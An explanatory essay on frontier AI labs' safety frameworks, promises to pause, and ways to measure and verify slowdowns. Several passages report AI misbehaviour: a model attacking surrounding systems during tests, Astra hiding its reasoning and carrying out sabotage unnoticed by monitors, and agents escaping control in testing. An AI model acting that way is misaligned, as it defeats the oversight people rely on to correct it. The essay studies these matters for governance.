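OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can do all the laboratory work itself once connected to the equipment.

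Suppose Heron's lab adopted these rules and Heron reached High in cybersecurity. The lab could keep training Heron under stronger security. It would need safeguards against misuse before selling Heron, and safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. If Heron reached Critical, the lab would have to stop developing it until the lab had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none when it published the framework in April 2025, and the examples in the framework's appendix are all for High.

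OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical, and they are far apart. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024, and this triggers only stronger security. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of that is making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A lab moving three times as fast as in 2024 would be well short of that fivefold speedup and would have no reason under the framework to slow down.

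OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the panel, makes the final decision and can act without the panel's advice. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

OpenAI can also change what it tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles persuasion through its usage rules, which don't require it to hold back a model.

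### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic made a broader promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Such a promise covers pretraining as well as release. If Heron's lab had made this promise and expected Heron to pass the next threshold in March, the lab would have had to finish the safeguards by then or stop training.

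Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years. In its published version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It had also meant its tests to leave a margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but found that its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic publishes each revision with the changes marked.

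The largest change came in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that misaligned models posed little risk. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and with it the promise to pause. The timing looks bad, although a rewrite of that size must have begun before the 10 February statement.

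Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

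One reply is that a promise to pause matters most when a lab would lose ground to rivals by pausing. A lab with no serious rivals gives up little by waiting, so a promise that depends on rivals tends to lapse just when it would make a difference. Another concern, which Chris Painter of METR raised with TIME in February after seeing a draft, is that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new text gives some grounds for this concern, because Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of safeguards, and acknowledges that they may disagree widely about what a good argument is.

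Anthropic's reasoning for dropping its promise to pause is more persuasive for a long pause than for a short one. A lab that stopped for two years would probably lose its influence over how others build AI, but a lab that stopped for six weeks would not. The old promise had no time limit, and Anthropic could have added one instead of dropping the promise.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

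Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters, vetting of users who want exemptions from the filters, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security for the model weights. For models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new weapons, Anthropic extends the same protections to more kinds of use. It also promises to publish its assessment of the risk from misaligned models with access to sensitive systems.

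The threshold most relevant to pacing concerns automated research. A lab crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic defines this doubling strictly. If computing and methods each used to improve threefold a year, the combined gain was

3 × 3 = 9 times

and a doubled rate means two years of such gains in one, or

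9 × 9 = 81 times.

Researchers could therefore become twice as productive without crossing the threshold, because twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, just short of a doubling. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market debut. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

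Anthropic doesn't have to slow down if it crosses the research threshold. It promises to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development so that other AI systems can search the logs for problems, test alignment systematically, and produce risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that neither state-backed hackers nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic had bound itself to that standard, it might well have had to stop until it could make the argument.

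The February version still included a narrower promise. TIME reported that it called for delaying development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition may seldom hold for long.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews can expose a poor decision, but they don't stop a training run.

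### Who has promised to slow what

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as an element that labs' policies share, but the conditions differ a great deal between labs.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promised to review a safety case, a written argument that a risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached a critical level of capability. It promised the same before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research.

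Meta's framework of February 2025 classified a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model and limit access to a few experts. It would not release a high-risk model, the next category down, until it had reduced the risk.

xAI, the developer of Grok, set numbers in August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects and was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Numbers are easier to check than arguments, but the second one is a very low bar.

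In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and calls for suspending development, deployment or both if a model is in the red zone.

In every case the lab itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold. The table shows which levers each document covers. The last four rows describe versions from 2025, and those labs may have changed their rules since.

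| Lab and version | Pretraining | Post-training | Use in its own research | Agent autonomy | Breadth of release | API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay only under conditions about rivals | Delay only under conditions about rivals | – | – | Safeguards against misuse | Vetting for exemptions from filters |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt at Critical | Halt at Critical | Safeguards before large-scale use, at High in cybersecurity | – | Safeguards before release, from High | – |
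| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | – | – | Safety case before large-scale use | – | Safety case before release | – |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop at critical | Stop at critical | A few experts only, at critical | – | No release at high | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | – | – | – | – | Model must pass set tests | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Suspend in the red zone | Suspend in the red zone | – | – | Suspend in the red zone | – |

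The column for agent autonomy is empty, although agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026. OpenAI mentions restricted permissions, human approval, and identity checks and rate limits on its API, but only as examples of safeguards it might choose. Labs may prefer to keep these choices flexible because they adjust them often. But limiting autonomy is one of the quickest ways to reduce risk, so a promise to do it at a given threshold would be fairly easy to keep.

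Almost every commitment in the table is conditional. No lab in the table has promised to wait a set number of days or to keep a training run below a certain size. Outsiders could check either of those promises more easily than they could check whether a safeguard is adequate.

The promises about pretraining also take effect late, because a lab can't test a model before it exists. OpenAI can choose to test a model partway through development if it forecasts a severe risk. Suppose it doesn't, and Heron finishes pretraining in May and tests as Critical in June. The halt would stop Heron's post-training but come too late to prevent theft of its weights. The frameworks leave it unclear whether a halt covers only that model or every model the lab is training.

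### When a rival goes first

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It argues that the danger is then already in the world, and its own safeguards can do less to reduce it. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

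Suppose Heron's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks, and a rival sells an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. Heron's lab could relax its filters to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If a third lab then compared itself with Heron's, it could set its filters just above 60%. Requiring each lab to be more protective than the weakest one therefore doesn't keep the general standard high. The standard depends on how strictly each lab applies the test of overall risk, because increases in risk that each look negligible can add up.

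Anthropic has made some commitments to follow its own recommendations for the industry, but they apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in place until it can prove that a rival has been careless. So when nobody knows what a rival is doing, as is often the case, OpenAI's safeguards still apply but Anthropic's stricter commitments don't.

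A rival's model can also affect whether a company's own model meets a threshold, even without a special clause. If another company's model already enables an attack, Meta's next model no longer "uniquely" enables it and may fall outside the critical category. OpenAI avoided this in its High threshold for biology by comparing a model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons similarly uses a world with only the AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

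Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they do much less good if only one company adopts them. This is probably true of expensive security against theft, since a thief can choose the least protected lab. It is less true of safeguards against a lab losing control of its own model, because those safeguards work whatever rivals do.

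### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its promise to halt. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

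Two parts of the framework applied, and they don't quite match. The table of thresholds requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified a Critical standard. The main text requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It hadn't done so, so there was no published standard for Astra to meet.

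OpenAI's response was closer to the milder requirement. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. On that reading, the company did less than it had promised. OpenAI's best defence is that being unable to rule out a capability is different from finding it.

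| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Disclosed that it could not rule out Critical, and paused some Astra work |
| 18 August | Promised to revise the framework, with its largest RL run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra to the public |

By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had restarted the large run and decided that its safeguards were sufficient, so a halt that began with the confirmation would have ended the same day. OpenAI made good use of the weeks of doubt by working on safeguards. But a lab that reads its framework as requiring a halt only after confirmation can keep training a model for as long as it is unsure how dangerous the model is. Heron's lab could prevent this by promising to treat a model as Critical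 from the day it can no longer rule that out.

The slowdown also had causes other than the framework. Axios reported that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The break-in at Hugging Face had also prompted the two-week pause in RL.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company determined whether Astra met the capability threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected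 operating system. These results are strong evidence that Astra met the threshold.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't set a numerical threshold. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI also relies heavily on separate filters and monitoring for suspicious accounts to stop what the model lets through.

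The results on misalignment were more encouraging. OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When researchers told it to, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed by the company's monitors, which are one of the safeguards OpenAI counted as sufficient. The company said that these were mostly tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

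OpenAI held back Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for longer than the rest of the release. A small group of testers got them first, with approved defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the broadly available version came with tighter limits, and that its safeguards might block legitimate tasks by mistake.

OpenAI has taken longer to deliver the revision it promised in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI still used the April 2025 definitions when it classified Astra in September. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards in order, from sealed environments during research to alignment tests before internal use and protections at release.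 As of early December, it does not appear to have published a new version of the framework. Without one, the company will face the same two mismatched requirements if its next model also reaches Critical.

### Promises and later practices

Much of what slowed the labs in 2026 does not appear in any framework. Amodei lists Anthropic's November measures, including the 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, as voluntary actions. On 2 December, Anthropic's (2026) policy page still listed the July version as current. In a blog post, OpenAI announced its rule about pausing work after a serious alarm and wrote that its approach had to go beyond the existing framework.

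In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress toward them, but states that they are not hard commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that one goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The framework is due in January 2027, the same month as the start of Anthropic's postponed pretraining run.

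A lab that weakens its framework normally has to publish the new text, which critics can compare with the old one, but it can abandon a practice without telling anyone. If Heron's lab shortened its wait from 14 days to three, outsiders might never find out.

The written promises of 2026 were a poor guide to what labs did. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run after withdrawing its general promise to pause, while OpenAI had promised a halt but carried out a partial slowdown. The leaders of both companies evidently wanted to slow down somewhat, and they would probably have done so without a framework. A binding promise would be more useful under executives who didn't want to slow down, but no lab has yet shown how well its framework would work in that situation.

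### Does any law require a lab to slow down?

Governments first asked labs for voluntary promises. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that labs set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards weren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such thresholds. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab now called Z.ai. The companies also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

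The commitment that companies signed in Seoul is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody can enforce it. OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework when it reported on its progress. Anthropic has made its strictest commitments depend on what its rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, since that made no such exception.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law doesn't require them to slow down, but a lab that promises a halt in its framework and then carries on may be fined up to $1 million. The lab can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Promises therefore have some legal force, which gives a cautious lawyer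 a reason to keep them vague.

A lab can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the requirements of SB 53 and the EU. It notes that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. It isn't clear that California could enforce the promise to halt at Critical if that promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

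New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't require a slowdown either.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a written commitment to slow down. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they have to take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model. The European Commission can question how they reached that judgement. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two labs with equally dangerous models can have different obligations.

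## How can outsiders tell whether a lab has slowed down?

Outsiders often can't confirm a delay because they would have to compare what a lab did with what it had planned to do, and labs rarely publish their plans. When Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, for example, only Anthropic knew whether it had really planned to start in November.

Suppose Heron's lab announces that it is moving the release from October to January for safety. That may be true, but the lab may also be waiting for a new data centre that won't have power until December, or the model may have done badly in early tests. Outsiders see the same January release in all three cases, so the delay alone doesn't show them which explanation is true. The reason matters because a lab that is waiting for electricity will go ahead once it has power, whether or not its safeguards are ready.

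A real slowdown can also look like an acceleration. Suppose the model before Heron took twelve months to build, and help from AI would let the lab finish Heron in seven. If the lab deliberately takes ten, it has delayed Heron by three months, but outsiders see it working faster than before. This could easily happen at Anthropic, where METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed. A lab at twice its old pace could slow down by a quarter and still work at one and a half times its old pace.

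Outsiders can avoid guessing at the plan by measuring how fast a lab is moving now, preferably against a limit that it published beforehand.

### What there is to measure

| Measure | Levers it can detect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Pretraining scale, large RL runs | Better methods get more from each operation |
| Scores on capability indexes | Pretraining and post-training combined | The tests may be too easy, and the lab may leave out unreleased models |
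| Time between models | Breadth of release, API access | Research can speed up while releases slow down |
| Computing given to research | Pretraining, post-training, use of models in research | The lab can relabel work or hide computers |
| Staff assignments | Pretraining, post-training | Agents can replace the people who left |

None of these detects a change in agents' autonomy. For that, outsiders would need to know what agents may do and who checks them.

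A lab can easily count the operations it uses, but outsiders have difficulty estimating them. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), outside estimates for most of the Claude models released in 2026 were far too high. If estimates can be that far off, an outsider might not notice a lab halving the number of operations in its next run.

Release dates are public, but they are a poor guide to the pace of research. About two months passed between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and 5.1, and about three between 5.1 and 5.2. Someone watching only releases might have concluded that Anthropic was slowing down, even though METR was studying its acceleration during those months.

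Staff numbers are becoming less informative as agents do more of the work. Suppose Heron's lab has 100 researchers, each with 5.7 workdays of agent time for every day they work, as at OpenAI in October. The researchers and agents together supply 670 workdays of labour a day. If the lab moves 20 researchers to safety and the remaining 80 increase their agent use to 7.4 workdays each, the total is 672. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's, but the transfer still slows the lab less than the change in headcount suggests.

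### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A slowdown is supposed to hold back models' capabilities, and a capabilities index comes closest to measuring them. No single test is enough, because the tests that challenged models in 2024 are too easy for those of 2026. The Epoch index uses item response theory to combine many tests. This statistical method also lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index puts models and tests on a common scale, and that a model doesn't have to take every test.

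In the usual form of the theory, a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Analysts find the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit a table of known scores, which has many gaps. If Heron has taken only a mathematics test and a rival only a coding test, a third model that has taken both lets analysts compare the two. The scale's units and zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius.

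The formula also shows how easy tests can hide progress. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1 (invented figures), a model that improves from 160 to 170 raises its score from 73% to 88%. One that improves from 190 to 200 goes from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about one more right answer in 100 questions. An analyst could easily mistake the second improvement for a slowdown. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

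How fast a lab seems to be progressing also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on other measures but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent RL has not focused on such tasks. A lab that wanted to look slow could therefore choose to publish results from tests of skills it had not focused on in training.

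Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, using internal tests as well as public ones. This lets it score models that nobody outside can use, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, which reflects how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model predicts text one token at a time, and

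loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal code it keeps out of training. A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it gave the right token a typical probability of 37%. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next group of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, and thinks advances in pretraining itself could come as early as 2027.

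Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. Loss responds quickly to changes in pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, if a lab delayed all its pretraining progress by six months, its loss would be 0.078 higher than it would otherwise have been. That is more than OpenAI's loss fell in the three years to the end of 2025. Some of the acceleration may be a measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI acknowledges its test dataset is small, but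 doubts that this explains the curve.

Loss doesn't measure the effect of RL. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in loss, so an outsider who looked only at loss would have thought OpenAI had almost stopped improving its models. Kaplan, of Anthropic, used OpenAI's models to make the same point. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

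Comparing two labs is harder still, because each tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose Heron and a rival model predict the same line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 8. If Heron's lab splits the line into ten tokens and the rival's lab splits it into eight, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create one shared test set for all labs.

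Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test data would make its loss infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still appear nowhere near the limit on loss. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out what the lab had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party decides whether labs have kept to it. In the essay, Pachocki doesn't say who would decide.

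### What Kaplan proposes instead

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he doesn't think it can serve as a limit by itself. Loss doesn't capture the gains from RL, and it can change with the format of the test or the way the lab trained the model. A limit on pretraining might also push labs towards riskier RL.

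He would keep sharing loss data but add three other measures, which Faisal describes:

- a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index, so that gains from RL count
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the monitors that are supposed to catch it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Auditors inside each lab would verify the figures for models that outsiders can't use. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and calls the evidence so far preliminary and circumstantial.

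The second measure helps to decide whether a lab should go on, rather than showing how fast it is moving. That is arguably the more important question, because a lab whose models can evade its monitors may be in more danger than a faster lab whose models can't. The third measure is closest to what Amodei fears, but nobody can yet measure it precisely. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times. A lab that stopped all progress for six weeks would make about 12% less progress that year, and an estimate with so wide a range would not reveal the difference.

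Kaplan's list sets no numerical threshold at which a lab would have to stop. Without one, a set of measures can show that a lab has sped up, but not that it has gone too fast. Pachocki at least indicated where he expects the next jump in ability.

### Counting the chips

The remaining measure is how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three from inside the company.

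The AI Futures Project wants regular reports of this kind, checked by auditors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing needs them, including rules that don't mention computing. Suppose Heron's lab promises not to use Heron for capabilities research for 14 days. An auditor can read the logs of every computer the lab admits to having, but that proves little if the lab is running Heron on computers it hasn't disclosed.

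To produce the proposed reports, a lab would keep a database recording how many chip-hours each job used, what kind of work it was, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. An auditor would check these records before the lab published the totals. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of a lab's computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which would be small enough to distinguish 66% from 20%. They concede that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if labs try to get around it.

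Labs would have good reason to disguise capabilities work, most simply by giving it another name. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything a lab does as capabilities work would prevent this. But it would also give the lab no reason to move computing power to safety work. They therefore allow exceptions but count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly counting a harmless project does less damage than missing a dangerous one.

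This seems the most promising measure in the table. It covers several levers at once, and a lab can change the figure within weeks. But it measures effort rather than results. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab that cuts its research computing by two-thirds would, after about seven months, get as much from the remaining third as it got from the full amount before the cut.

### Evaluators inside the lab

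All of these measures require someone to check figures that a lab would rather keep private. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists with lasting access similar to an employee's. They would verify that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for making pacing verifiable, compared it to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other labs did.

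Anthropic announced on 15 October that the access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it for money.

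By then Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Altman has said includes an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Anthropic says the signatories also pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Such a partnership can be much looser than giving an auditor a desk in the office and access to internal systems, so a company might keep its pledge without offering what Amodei had in mind.

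METR had already used such access to estimate AI's effect on Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Outsiders could not have produced the same estimate from public information.

### Access by permission

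The same study shows how much an evaluator depends on the lab. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions. But it can require them to remove confidential information, and in METR's study Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it.

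Members of the British parliament asked about these redactions in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give their committee the full report or the missing information, which the company considers commercially sensitive and useful to other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is partly sound, because publishing its best methods would speed up its rivals and defeat the purpose of pacing. But it doesn't explain why a second evaluator or a government agency couldn't examine the evidence in confidence.

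A less defensible limit concerned computing. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic considers the allocation of computing one of the three things the public most needs to know. Until someone independent checks the split, people have to rely on the company's own account of it.

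Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, is too close to the labs, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. During the study at Anthropic, one member of METR's team received a job offer from the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

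The charge about independence is weaker than it sounds, because METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of its models. Earlier in the year, METR had also publicly reported that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The charge about authority is much harder to answer, because Anthropic could send the evaluators home if it disliked their findings, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR acknowledges that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. In his November essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Such a law would remove this weakness if it gave evaluators a right to stay.

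Lawsuits are one way for outsiders to get information without a lab's permission, because a court can order the lab to hand over documents, which no evaluator can do. According to The Rupture Brief, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

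### Predictable and verifiable pacing

After the pauses of August, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't meet that standard, because the company chose it alone, measured it against a private plan, and will decide when to end it. The 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research comes closer, because Anthropic announced its length in advance. To check it, though, an outsider would need to know when each model finished training and how the company used its computers for the next two weeks.

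A loss limit would be predictable once labs agreed on a number, and verifiable once an auditor could inspect their training. A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research could be both predictable and verifiable sooner, because it doesn't depend on predicting which abilities appear at which loss. The cap would need an agreed definition of capabilities research, complete records, and auditors whom the lab can't dismiss for reporting a breach. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out such details now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

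Suppose Heron's lab announces in January that capabilities research will use no more than 40% of its computing until its safeguards pass a particular test, and an auditor publishes the share every month. If the figure for June is 55% and the safeguards haven't passed, outsiders can tell that the lab has broken its promise without knowing when it had originally planned to release Heron.

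## Does one lab's slowdown matter if its rivals continue?

Suppose an auditor confirms that Heron's lab has held back a dangerous capability for six weeks. If another lab develops the same capability in the meantime, the world still faces the danger, and the other lab's safeguards may be weaker.

### A delay counts only up to the lead

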